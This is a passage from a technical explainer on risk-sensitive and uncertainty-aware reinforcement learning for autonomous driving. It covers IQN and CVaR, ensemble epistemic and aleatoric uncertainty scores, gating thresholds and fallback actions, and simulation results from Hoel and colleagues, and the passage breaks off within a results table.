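An IQN network takes τ as an extra input next to the state and returns one value per action, Z_τ(s, a). Averaging these values over many evenly spread τ gives the Q-value. The training target resembles that of DQN, except that it uses a randomly chosen quantile τ′ of the next state's return:

$$y_{\tau'} = r + \gamma\, Z_{\tau'}(s', a')$$

For every experience, Hoel and colleagues drew 32 values of τ and 32 of τ′ and compared each estimate with each target.

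The loss weights overestimates and underestimates according to τ. For τ = 0.1, a target below the estimate pulls it down with weight 0.9, and a target above pulls it up with weight 0.1. If the strength of each pull does not depend on the size of the error, the pulls balance when one target in ten lies below the estimate, so the estimate is the 10% quantile. For τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and the estimate settles at the median.

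In practice the size of the error does matter a little, because the loss is squared for small errors to make training smoother, and grows linearly only beyond a limit. Hoel and colleagues list a limit of 10, in a task where most returns lie between −10 and 10, so the squared part covers many of the errors. For the risky action, the estimate that minimises this loss at τ = 0.05 is about −5.3, while the true quantile is −10. The trained network's estimate would still show that the action is dangerous, but it would understate how bad the worst outcomes are.

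With the quantile function, an agent can give more weight to bad outcomes when it chooses an action. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and the agent is *risk-neutral*. With α = 0.5, CVaR is the mean of the worse half of the outcomes. For the risky action, a fifth of that half are crashes, so its CVaR is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6. If another action always returns 7, a risk-neutral agent still prefers the risky action, which returns 8 on average, but an agent with α = 0.5 prefers the certain 7.

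### Caution at an occluded intersection

Hoel and colleagues tested this at a simulated intersection where obstacles hid the crossing road. A 12-metre truck started 200 metres away at 15 m/s and had to yield to crossing cars, one of which entered the simulation every ten seconds on average. They trained each agent five times and tested it on 1,000 drives.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
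| DQN | 10.7% | 15.9 s |
| IQN, risk-neutral (α = 1) | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| IQN, worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5) | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

The risk-neutral agents drove through at full speed whenever they saw no car. The agent with α = 0.5 slowed down before the hidden area so that it could stop if a car appeared. In one situation with a hidden car approaching, both IQN agents predicted a small probability of a negative return, but only the agent with α = 0.5 acted on it. Learning the distribution therefore changed how an agent drove only when the agent also used it to choose actions.

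The risk-neutral agents accepted so many crashes because of the reward function. At γ = 0.95, reaching the goal is worth 4.4 points at the start of the drive if it takes 15.8 seconds, but only 2.9 if it takes 24.0 seconds. A crash after about 14 seconds subtracts 4.9 points. If 10.8% of the fast drives end in a crash, driving fast is still worth 3.4 points on average, more than the 2.9 for driving slowly. Among the worse half of the fast drives, 21.6% end in a crash and the average falls to 2.4, so an agent with α = 0.5 slows down. This rough calculation treats the whole drive as a single decision and ignores the penalty for near misses, but it reproduces both choices.

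By the same calculation, raising the collision penalty from 10 points to about 20 would make a risk-neutral agent slow down too. Hoel and colleagues warn that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training and that a complex reward function is hard to balance. But doubling one penalty is a modest change, so the experiment does not show that CVaR was necessary. The collision rates are higher than they would be among ordinary drivers, because the simulated cars ignored the truck and never braked for it.

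An IQN agent can also be made cautious without changing its training. Hoel and colleagues measure the aleatoric uncertainty of an action as the variance of its return over 32 evenly spaced values of τ, and replace the action if this variance exceeds a limit. In one test in denser traffic, a car approached the intersection slowly because the car ahead of it had just turned off. The agent predicted that the second car would turn as well and rated going as the best action. But it also predicted a small chance of a collision, which gave a variance of 12.0. Any limit below that would have made the agent's truck wait.

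Engineers can adjust such a limit after training, whereas a new α requires a new training run. In an earlier driving study, Bernhard and colleagues lowered α after training and reported fewer collisions, but Hoel and colleagues use a small decision problem to show why this can go wrong. Suppose an agent can either stop, for a return of 0, or continue to a second choice between a certain 1 and a gamble that pays 5 or −1 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble, so it learns in training that continuing leads to 5 or −1. If someone then sets α to 0.5, continuing appears to be worth −1 and the agent stops. It would have done better to continue and take the certain 1, but its estimates are still based on taking the gamble.

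### Combining the two scores

Like DQN, IQN trains a single network and gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (EQN), the method that Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an ensemble of quantile networks, each with its own prior:

$$Z_{k,\tau}(s,a) = f_{k,\tau}(s,a) + \beta\, p_{k,\tau}(s,a)$$

Each member now predicts a whole curve of returns over τ, and EQN derives two scores from these curves:

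$$\text{aleatoric: } \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}]\big] \qquad\qquad \text{epistemic: } \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big]$$

The program computes the aleatoric score by averaging the members' curves into one and taking its variance over τ. It computes the epistemic score by averaging each member's curve over τ, which gives that member's Q-value, and taking the variance of the Q-values across members. The agent takes the action it chose only if both scores are below their limits.

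These scores look like the two parts of a standard formula, the *law of total variance*, but they are not. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, start from that law, which for an ensemble reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{Var}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big]$$

The last term is EQN's epistemic score. The term before it takes the variance within each member and then averages across members, while EQN averages first. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Member 1 predicts returns of 0 and 10, and member 2 predicts 10 and 10.

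- EQN's average curve is 5 and 10, so its aleatoric score is 6.25.
- The members' Q-values are 5 and 10, so the epistemic score is also 6.25.
- The variance within member 1 is 25 and within member 2 it is 0, which gives an average of 12.5.
- The four predictions together, 0, 10, 10 and 10, have a variance of 18.75, which equals 12.5 + 6.25.

EQN's two scores add up to only 12.5, which leaves out 6.25 of the total variance. That 6.25 arises because the members disagree about how risky the action is. Member 1 predicts a gamble, while member 2 predicts certain success. More data would show which member is right, so this part is epistemic in origin, but the law of total variance places it in the aleatoric term, and neither of EQN's scores includes it.

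The scores do not have to add up to the total for a gate with two separate limits. But averaging the members' curves before computing the variance can hide a wide spread predicted by a single member. If nine members predict 10 with certainty and the tenth predicts −10 or 10 with equal probability, EQN's aleatoric score is 1, while the average variance within the members is 10. The epistemic score is 9 and would probably trigger the gate instead.

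The epistemic score can also miss disagreement entirely. If one member predicts a return of 5 with certainty and the other predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability, both have a Q-value of 5 and the epistemic score is zero, even though the action is safe according to the first member and risky according to the second.

### Scores that compare tails or whole distributions

Two 2026 driving papers use scores that detect this kind of disagreement. Li and colleagues compute the CVaR of each member's distribution and take the standard deviation across the ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) compares the variance of the CVaR estimates with a second score, based on the *Wasserstein distance*. The distance between two members is the average gap between their curves over all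 τ, and the score is the mean distance over all pairs.

The following table applies the scores to two members that each predict two equally likely returns, with α = 0.5 for CVaR. It gives standard deviations instead of variances so that all entries are in reward points.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Spread of Q-values | Spread of CVaR | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
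| 0 or 10 | 10 or 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 or 5 | 0 or 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 or 10 | 0 or 20 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

All three scores are correctly zero when the members predict the same gamble, because more training would not help. The spread of CVaR is largest when the members disagree about bad outcomes, and it is zero in the last row, where they disagree only about how good the better outcome is. This suits a score meant to prevent crashes, but it misses evidence of unfamiliar traffic, because members that disagree about good outcomes also lack data. The Wasserstein distance registers every difference between the curves but does not distinguish harmful from harmless ones.

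Abouelazm and colleagues compared CVaR and the Wasserstein distance by using each to decide when an agent in training should ask an expert for help. The agent learned to cross intersections without traffic lights in the driving simulator CARLA, from camera and lidar data. In the densest traffic, with help in blocks of five steps, the agent succeeded in 60.7% of drives with CVaR and 57.8% with the Wasserstein distance. With blocks of ten steps, the Wasserstein distance led by 60.6% to 59.3%, although the paper reports that CVaR consistently led to higher success. Each result comes from three training runs, and the standard deviations range from 2.7 to 9.7 percentage points, so the data don't show that either score is better. The comparison measures how well the agent drives after training, not how accurately the scores identify situations it doesn't know.

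Both papers also restrict their aleatoric score to bad outcomes. Li and colleagues take the variance within the worst part of each member's distribution and then average over members, as in the law of total variance. Abouelazm and colleagues average the members' curves first, as EQN does. Neither score always rises with the danger. For example, if half of all outcomes are crashes worth −10 and α = 0.5, the worst half contains only crashes, so its variance is zero. The CVaR is still −10, so an agent that chooses actions by CVaR would avoid this action if it had a better option.

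Li and colleagues add their two variances to obtain a total. This total is the exact variance of an outcome drawn by picking a random member and then a random outcome from the worst part of that member's predictions. It differs from the variance of the worst part of all members' predictions pooled together. Suppose one member predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 10 or 20 with equal probability. The worst half of the pooled predictions contains only zeros and has no variance, but the total of Li and colleagues is 25.

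The scores can only measure the disagreement that remains between ensemble members after training. Li and colleagues use separate networks with bootstrapping and priors, as EQN does, but they train every member towards the average of the ensemble's target networks. This shared target can delay a warning about later states. Abouelazm and colleagues use ensemble members that share an encoder, so the members can make correlated errors.

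### Scoring an action or a whole state

Abouelazm et al. average the epistemic score over all available actions, so each state has a single score. They argue that this is more stable and that missing knowledge concerns the state as a whole. They compute the aleatoric score only for the action the agent intends to take. Hoel et al. and Li et al. compute both scores for individual actions.

The average over actions has a serious drawback for a gate in a moving vehicle, because a trained agent seldom takes actions with low estimated value and so has little data on them. In the highway test with the stopped vehicle, Hoel and colleagues found that c_v was orders of magnitude larger for changing lane than for staying in lane. An average over all ten actions would mostly reflect manoeuvres the agent would not choose, and it would hide that one familiar action, such as gentle braking, might still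 be available.

During training, the average over actions makes more sense, because an agent that has tried only one action in a state may be missing a better one and so has good reason to consult an expert. Abouelazm and colleagues also compare each score with its own recent values, so a constantly high score does not trigger a request by itself.

### How cleanly the two uncertainties separate

No formula could completely separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the networks learn both from the same limited data, and chance outcomes in that data make the networks disagree. The returns of the risky action with one crash in ten have a standard deviation of 6. If each member learned from 100 independent examples of this action, their Q-values would differ by about 0.6, whereas they would agree after 100 examples of an action that always returns 8. The epistemic score is therefore higher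 for the risky action, although the agent has tried both equally often. The higher score may be appropriate, since a random outcome takes more data to estimate and the agent's estimate for the risky action is less certain. But it means that the score can't be read as a count of how often the agent has seen a situation.

Missing data also distort the aleatoric score, because the predicted distribution is an estimate. In an unfamiliar state, a network can predict certain success when the outcome is actually uncertain, or the reverse. EQN's prior networks take τ as an input, so they can add random variation along each member's curve wherever training has not cancelled their effect. Averaging over ten members reduces this variation but does not remove it. The aleatoric score is therefore informative only where the epistemic score is low, which supports EQN's rule that both scores must pass.

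There is little evidence on whether the epistemic and aleatoric scores stay distinct when a speeding car is also hidden from view. When Hoel and colleagues tested unfamiliar speeds in 2021, they started the truck where it could see the crossing road, to exclude aleatoric uncertainty. This makes the epistemic score easier to interpret, but it means the test did not cover both kinds of uncertainty together.

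The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the state description. At the same intersection, the agent received each visible car's position, speed and heading, but not its indicator lights. Whether an approaching car would turn was therefore partly a matter of chance, however long the agent trained. If engineers added the indicator lights to the state, the agent could learn to predict many turns, and some of the aleatoric uncertainty would become uncertainty that training can remove.

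## Setting the threshold and choosing the fallback action

An uncertainty score affects how the vehicle drives only through a rule, called the *gate*, that blocks an action if the score exceeds a threshold. The vehicle then takes another action from the agent's list or uses a *fallback*, an action or policy that engineers defined in advance. Hoel and colleagues switch the gate on only after training.

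### Two gating rules

In both studies of 2020, the gate tests every action:

1. Compute the mean Q-value and the coefficient of variation, c_v, of each available action.
2. Remove every action whose c_v exceeds the threshold.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest mean Q-value.
4. If no action remains, use the fallback.

In the 2021 study, Hoel and colleagues test only the action that the agent prefers:

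1. Find the action with the highest mean Q-value.
2. Compute the variance of its Q-values across the ensemble. For an EQN agent, compute the aleatoric variance too.
3. If each variance is below its limit, take the action.
4. Otherwise, follow the fallback policy.

The two rules lead to different driving when the preferred action fails the test but another action passes. This happened in a highway test where a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake while a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane to the truck's left. Changing lanes had the highest mean Q-value, but its c_v was above 0.025, exceeding the threshold of 0.02. Staying in lane and braking at 1 m/s² had a c_v of about 0.015. Under the 2020 rule, the truck braked gently until the car had passed, then changed lanes.

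The 2021 rule would have skipped the gentle braking and gone straight to the fallback, which on the highway is to stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s². Suppose the truck is doing 25 m/s when the car comes into sensor range 200 metres behind it, and the agent keeps preferring the blocked lane change until the car draws level. With gentle braking, the car draws level after about 6 seconds, when the truck has slowed to 19 m/s. With the fallback, it draws level after 5 seconds, but the truck has slowed to 5 m/s, while the slowest drivers in training had a desired speed of 15 m/s.

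But the 2020 rule sets no minimum Q-value for the remaining actions. Suppose keeping speed has a mean Q-value of 60 and a c_v of 0.05, gentle braking has 55 and 0.04, and moving left has 20 and 0.01. The 2020 rule moves the truck left, even though every ensemble member gives that action a low value, while the 2021 rule uses the fallback. Such cases should be unusual, since poorly rated actions normally have a high c_v. Engineers could prevent them by also removing any action whose value is too far below the best.

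Neither rule tests the fallback. On the highway, hard braking is one of the agent's ten actions, so the gate has already rejected it as too uncertain when it is used as the fallback. Using it anyway makes sense only if engineers have reasons to trust hard braking that do not depend on the ensemble.

### Reading the threshold off familiar traffic

Hoel and colleagues chose the 2020 thresholds by letting the agent drive in familiar traffic with the gate switched off and recording the c_v of the actions it took. On the highway, c_v settled at around 0.01 after about four million training steps and varied little, so they set the threshold at 0.02. At the intersection, c_v had a mean of 0.04 and a 99th percentile of 0.15, and they set the threshold at 0.2.

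The exact threshold matters more in some situations than in others. Oncoming vehicles on the one-way highway raised c_v above 0.2, so even a threshold several times higher would have detected them. The margins were much smaller next to the speeding car. A threshold of 0.01 would have blocked the gentle braking as well as the lane change, and a high enough one would have allowed the lane change.

The recorded scores cover only the actions the agent chose, but the 2020 gate also tests the other actions, which often have a higher c_v. If the preferred action narrowly fails, the alternatives may therefore fail too, and the vehicle would then use the fallback more often than the rule's wording suggests.

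The gate also changes which situations the agent encounters next. A truck that has just braked from 25 to 5 m/s on a highway is in a state the agent rarely reached without the gate. The c_v may be high for that reason alone, which would keep the fallback active. Scores recorded with the gate off cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

In the 2021 study, strict limits slowed the EQN agent in dense but familiar traffic. It took 32.0 seconds on average to cross the intersection without any limits, 47.2 seconds with an aleatoric limit of 1.5 (as a standard deviation), and 71.1 seconds with an aleatoric limit of 1.0. Adding an epistemic limit of 1.0 to the aleatoric limit of 1.5 raised the time only to 48.9 seconds, which is within the variation between training runs. The delay therefore came almost entirely from the aleatoric limit.

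### From single decisions to whole drives

A *false alarm* occurs when the gate fires on an acceptable action, and a *miss* occurs when it does not fire on a dangerous one. At the 2020 intersection, fewer than 1% of the actions chosen in familiar traffic had a c_v above the threshold. Nearly all of these were presumably false alarms, although a few preceded collisions.

A rate of 1% sounds negligible, but the agent made four decisions a second and a drive could last 20 seconds, which gives 80 decisions. If each decision had a 1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one alarm per drive would be

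$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$$

Successive decisions in a drive are not independent, because the traffic hardly changes in a quarter of a second. A state that raises an alarm is usually followed by others that do the same. If 1% of decisions raise an alarm, a drive of 80 decisions contains 0.8 alarms on average. If those alarms come in runs of ten, the average is 0.08 runs per drive, so at most 8% of drives contain an alarm.

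The rate per decision is therefore a poor guide to the rate per drive. A 1% rate per decision could affect anywhere from 1% of drives, if every decision in an affected drive raises an alarm, to 80%, if no drive has more than one alarm. Even a low rate per decision also adds up over time. At four decisions a second, an hour of driving contains 14,400 decisions, so a 1% rate produces 144 alarms. Even if these came in runs of ten, they would interrupt the drive about 14 times an hour.

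Engineers can avoid this problem by recording the highest score in each familiar drive and setting the threshold at a percentile of those maxima. This takes far more data. Hoel and colleagues evaluated the intersection agent on 100 drives at a time, so the 99th percentile of the maxima would depend on the one or two most extreme drives. The researchers leave a more systematic way of setting the threshold to future work.

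### Calibrating on known failures

Familiar drives contain hardly any of the situations the gate is supposed to catch. A threshold based on familiar drives can limit false alarms, but engineers can't tell from those drives how often the gate will miss such situations. To limit misses, they need a collection of situations in which they know the agent performs badly.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses such a collection for a system that controls a local electricity grid, including its generators and batteries. Like EQN, the system trains an ensemble of quantile networks, and its epistemic score measures how far their predicted distributions lie from the average distribution. If the score reaches the threshold, a conventional optimisation program takes over and computes the cheapest action that respects the grid's limits in the current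 time step.

To set the threshold, Zhang first runs the controller in simulated disturbances such as demand surges and sudden losses of solar power. A state counts as critical if the controller does much worse from there than a reference policy, either in reward or in violations of the grid's limits. The threshold is then a low quantile of the scores e_s in these critical states:

$$\text{threshold} = \mathrm{quantile}_{\varepsilon}\{\,e_s : s \text{ is a critical state}\,\}$$

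Here ε is the share of critical states that the gate is allowed to miss. With 100 critical states and ε = 0.1, the threshold lies just above the ten lowest scores, and the fallback takes over in the other 90.

In separate test episodes with ε = 0.1, the fallback activated in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violated limits. With ε = 0.2, it activated in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. Some episodes did need the fallback, so the 75.8% is not a false-alarm rate. But it shows that a system with a low tolerance for misses may spend much of its time under fallback control, at least when disturbances are common.

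If the scores of familiar and critical states overlap, no threshold can keep both false alarms and misses low. Suppose 1% of familiar decisions score above 0.15, while 10% of the decisions that led to crashes score below 0.08. A threshold of 0.15 limits false alarms to 1% but misses more than 10% of the decisions that led to crashes. Lowering it to 0.08 reduces misses to 10% but causes more false alarms, so reducing both would require a better score.

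Zhang's threshold limits misses only for failures that resemble the critical states. Other dangerous states can still score below the threshold if the networks map them to familiar features, however carefully the engineers chose ε. Zhang also calibrates each trained system separately, because independently trained ensembles produce scores on different scales. Recalibrating a driving agent after retraining makes sense too, because its old threshold may no longer fit.

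Engineers could collect critical states by simulating speeding or stopped vehicles. But if they also trained the agent on those simulations, the situations would no longer be unfamiliar. To measure how often the threshold misses unfamiliar traffic, they therefore have to keep some kinds of traffic out of the training.

### Separate thresholds for danger and ignorance

The c_v score mixes lack of experience with predicted danger. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) separates the two when training robot arms. For each proposed action, a separate network predicts the risk of a future safety violation, such as excessive force, and estimates how well the training data support that prediction. A recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its own threshold.

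Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. For a robot learning to plug in a USB connector, they chose 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in all three of their tasks, but this does not show how the number of unsafe events would change. With only 50 failures, even a gate that catches all of them could still have a true miss rate of almost 6% for failures of the same kind, at the usual 95% confidence level.

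Both thresholds contributed to safety. Across the three tasks, the combined gate had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than a gate on risk alone and 31.1% fewer than a gate on uncertainty alone. In the USB task, the robot averaged 32 unsafe events in three hours of training with the risk gate alone and 15 with the combined gate.

SEVI uses a single network instead of an ensemble. The network outputs its prediction and numbers that represent the strength of the evidence. Each decision took 2.6 milliseconds on the real robot, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. This difference matters little for tactical driving decisions, because an agent that decides four times a second has 250 milliseconds for each one. SEVI's pair of thresholds carries over to driving more directly, and an ensemble could also use it.

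### Three fallbacks for driving

Hoel and colleagues used a different fallback in each study. The distances in the table assume constant braking at the limit.

| Study | Fallback | Braking limit | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2020 | Stay in lane and brake | 4 m/s² | 78 m from 25 m/s |
| Intersection, 2020 | Give way to crossing traffic | 10 m/s² | 5 m from 10 m/s |
| Occluded intersection, 2021 | Stop before the junction if possible, otherwise follow the agent | 3 m/s² | 37.5 m from 15 m/s |

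At the 2020 intersection, the fallback could brake at 10 m/s², much harder than the agent. The agent's "give way" action could brake at no more than 5 m/s² and had to build up the braking gradually for comfort. From 10 m/s, the agent needed about 15 metres to stop, while the fallback needed 5. A braking rate of 10 m/s² is close to the most that good tyres achieve on dry asphalt, so a real vehicle could not rely on it in rain.

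This difference complicates comparisons between the agent with and without the gate, because some of the avoided collisions may be due to stronger brakes rather than to a good uncertainty estimate. A fairer comparison would give the ungated agent the same emergency brake, triggered, for example, by a simple rule about distance and speed. The other two studies do not have this problem because their fallback has no more braking power than the agent.

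In the 2021 study, the fallback has no effect once the truck is too close to stop, because it then returns the agent's own recommendation, which the gate has just rejected. At 15 m/s, the truck must start braking at least 37.5 metres before the stop line. It covers 15 metres between decisions, so the last decision that can still stop it may come as early as 52 metres before the line. A score that rises too late therefore counts as a miss in practice, even if it is accurate.

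SEVI's fallback is a policy trained on recordings of people steering the robot away from near-failures, with 150 or 200 recordings per task. It can do more than stop, but its training covers a limited range of situations. Its training reward depends only on the predicted risk, so it may steer the robot towards states where that risk is wrongly predicted to be low. A fixed braking action avoids this problem but cannot adapt to the situation.

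### When stopping is dangerous

Hoel and colleagues let the 2021 fallback follow the agent near the junction because a truck that always stopped could stop in the intersection and cause more collisions. If a truck doing 7 m/s starts to brake at 3 m/s² as its front crosses the stop line, it stops about 8 metres further on, probably in the path of crossing cars. If it kept driving, it would clear the junction within a few seconds. Stopping there was especially dangerous in the simulation because the cars never braked for the truck, but even attentive drivers may not have room to avoid it.

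A car that brakes hard on a highway risks being hit from behind, and the 2020 study's simulation probably underestimates this risk when the braking follows a false alarm. The simulated cars used a form of adaptive cruise control, which starts to react as soon as the vehicle ahead slows down. Human drivers take longer to react, and at 25 m/s a car travels 25 metres during each second of delay.

A vehicle that has stopped safely also needs a way to continue. If the fallback stops a truck behind a broken-down car, the car stays in view, the state remains unfamiliar, and the gate keeps blocking the agent's actions. In the 2021 tests, stricter limits on epistemic uncertainty led to fewer collisions, but more drives ran out of time. A simulated drive ends after 100 steps, while a real truck would block the road until a person or another program took over. Hoel and colleagues note that a real vehicle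 would need a more advanced fallback, such as a planner that computes a safe place to stop and a path to it.

The gate tests the action again at every decision, so a score that fluctuates around the threshold can also make the vehicle switch repeatedly between the agent's driving and the fallback's braking. The truck in the 2021 study could brake at up to 3 m/s² but accelerate at only 1 m/s², so it needed up to three seconds to regain the speed lost in one second of braking. If the gate fired at every fourth decision, the truck might not gain any speed. Other drivers would also find it hard to tell whether the truck was going to yield.

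The fallback action can't interrupt some manoeuvres. In the highway study, a lane change took four seconds and the agent could not abort it. If the score rose above the threshold after the first second, the fallback could still brake but could not return the truck to its old lane.

Shithil and Liu observed repeated switching between the agent and the recovery policy early in the robots' training. The gate rejected the agent's proposed action, the recovery policy moved the robot away, and the agent took over again and proposed a similar action. This became less frequent as the agent improved. A driving agent whose training has ended no longer improves, so it could repeat the cycle for as long as the situation lasts.

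A standard remedy in control engineering is *hysteresis*, which uses two thresholds. The fallback starts when the score rises above the higher threshold and ends only when the score falls below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, a score that moves between 0.18 and 0.22 triggers the fallback once instead of repeatedly, but each false alarm lasts longer. None of Hoel and colleagues' gates includes such a rule.

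### Robotaxis stopping in large numbers

Stopping when uncertain can disrupt traffic more widely if many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's robotaxis froze mid-ride across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross the intersection, while others stopped in the middle of it, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

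Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before choosing what to do. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then directed its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the vehicles to their depots in waves.

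None of these accounts attributes the stops or the requests for help to disagreement between value networks, and Waymo's system may work quite differently. But the incident shows a problem that any fleet would face if its vehicles stopped or asked for help when uncertain. A power cut puts all the vehicles in a city into the same unusual situation at once, so their alarms are not independent. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary days therefore cannot predict how many vehicles will need help at the same time.

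A fallback that depends on remote staff also has limited capacity. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a power cut raises this to 900 for one hour, 300 vehicles are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them waits another half hour. Each waiting vehicle may be blocking a lane. The staff may also become unreachable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut it covers also disrupted mobile phone networks, and that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the streets.

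After the power cut, Waymo announced a software update that would let its vehicles cross dark intersections "more decisively". The equivalent for a gate would be to raise the threshold in a situation that engineers have examined and consider manageable. Whether this improves safety depends on how often the confirmation checks had prevented a mistake, which the number of successful crossings does not measure.

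## What the highway and intersection simulations found

Most of the evidence for restricting a driving agent's actions when its ensemble disagrees comes from three simulation studies by Hoel and colleagues. In each study, they trained agents in one range of traffic conditions and then tested them in conditions outside that range.

| | Highway, 2020 | Intersection, 2020 | Occluded intersection, 2021 |
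|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | SUMO | Simulator from an earlier study | SUMO |
| Ego vehicle | 16 m truck with trailer | Vehicle of unspecified type | 12 m truck |
| Desired speeds of cars in training | 15–35 m/s | 8–12 m/s | 10–15 m/s |
| Unfamiliar traffic | Oncoming, stopped and 55 m/s vehicles | Cars at up to 20 m/s | Cars at up to 25 m/s |
| Training runs per agent | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Familiar test drives | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

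SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is a traffic simulator that models every vehicle individually. The familiar test drives came from the same random generator as the training drives, but the agents had not trained on them.

### Three situations on the highway

The highway had three lanes and 25 cars besides the truck. Hoel and colleagues placed slower cars ahead of the truck and faster ones behind it to encourage overtaking. With the gate off, both the ensemble and the DQN agents soon learned to brake and completed all 100 test drives without a collision, although the DQN agents occasionally crashed again later in training. Both kinds of agent eventually earned higher returns than SUMO's built-in driver model. The ensemble's return was slightly higher than DQN's and varied less between training runs.

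The gate therefore had little to prevent in familiar traffic, and the researchers then tested situations excluded from training. Oncoming vehicles raised c_v above 0.2, ten times the threshold. The paper reports this for "various situations" but omits how many there were and how the drives ended.

In the test with the stopped vehicle, the ensemble's value estimates were no better than DQN's. While the vehicle was far away, the ensemble, like DQN, gave the highest mean Q-value to keeping its speed, which would have caused a crash. The vehicle came into sensor range after four seconds, 200 metres ahead, and c_v immediately exceeded the threshold. The fallback needs 78 metres to stop the truck from 25 m/s, so a warning four seconds later would still have prevented the crash. DQN also braked, but too late to avoid hitting the vehicle.

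When a car approached from behind at 55 m/s, both agents again preferred a dangerous lane change into its path. The DQN agent changed lanes, and the car could not brake in time. The gate postponed the ensemble's lane change until the car had passed.

These cases show that the gate can prevent a crash that the agent's preferred actions would have caused. The paper describes only one starting arrangement for the stopped vehicle and one for the speeding car, so the results do not show how often the gate would prevent a crash. The paper does not vary the positions and speeds to find out when the gate brakes too late. It also does not test harmless situations, such as a stopped vehicle in a lane the truck does not need, to measure how often the gate brakes unnecessarily.

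### Faster cars at the 2020 intersection

Hoel and colleagues counted collisions at a simulated intersection, where the ego vehicle started at 10 m/s and had to cross a road with one to four other cars. Three quarters of those cars drove through and the rest stopped, whatever the ego vehicle did. In familiar traffic, the ensemble learned faster and crashed less than DQN, but it still crashed occasionally. In one crash, it braked too late to avoid the other car. Its c_v had risen while it was making the wrong decisions, and with the gate on, it braked in time. The gate prevented all collisions in the familiar test drives.

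To test unfamiliar traffic, the researchers gave all the other cars the same desired speed and varied it from 10 to 20 m/s. The gate prevented most of the collisions at speeds above the training range. It also fired at least once in a growing share of drives as the cars became faster. In one example, a car approached at 20 m/s, and the Q-values of both DQN and the ensemble implied the ego vehicle would get across first. With the gate on, every action failed its test as the ego vehicle neared the point where it had to brake, and the fallback stopped the vehicle.

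The paper shows the collision rates only as plotted curves, so the size of the improvement at each speed is hard to read. Part of the improvement may come from the fallback's brakes, which were twice as strong as the agent's. The growing share of drives with an alarm is better evidence of detection, because stronger brakes cannot make the first alarm in a drive more likely. But it does not prove that the score measured unfamiliarity, since faster cars also make crossing more dangerous.

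### Why rare situations in familiar traffic also score high

The crashes in familiar traffic had high disagreement scores, even though their speeds and positions could have occurred in training. Hoel and colleagues' explanation is that such states are rare in training, so the trainable networks do not learn to cancel their priors there.

Rare events have little influence under these training settings. Each ensemble member learns from a batch of 32 experiences at every step. If one kind of near-collision occurs once in 50,000 steps, it appears about once in every 1,560 batches. The other batches adjust the same weights to fit ordinary traffic. The memory holds at most 500,000 experiences, and new ones overwrite the oldest. A member that stores an experience uses it about 64 times on average before losing it.

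The shortage can get worse during training. As the agent learns to avoid near-collisions, it produces fewer new examples of them, while the old ones disappear from its memory. The networks may then become less accurate in those states, which would be a reason to keep the gate on in familiar traffic too. The study does not test this explanation directly, because it does not report how often the states before a crash occurred in training.

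The 2020 result could have another explanation, because the score used, c_v, also rises when the mean Q-value falls towards zero. In 2021, Hoel and colleagues used the variance, which a lower mean does not inflate, and again found slightly fewer collisions in familiar traffic when they limited epistemic uncertainty. Rarity is therefore the more plausible explanation for at least part of the effect.

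### Dense traffic at the occluded intersection

The 2021 study has the most detailed results for familiar traffic. In its dense scenario, a car entered the crossing road every two seconds on average, and the obstacles stood further from the intersection than in the sparse scenario. The truck had no advance information about which cars would go straight and which would turn right. Hoel and colleagues tested every agent on the same 1,000 drives. In the table, the values after ± are standard deviations across five training runs. The limits apply to the standard deviation of the return or of the Q-values.

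| Agent | Aleatoric limit | Epistemic limit | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | – | 4.0 ± 0.5% | 31.7 ± 1.1 s |
| IQN | None | – | 1.7 ± 0.3% | 33.0 ± 1.1 s |
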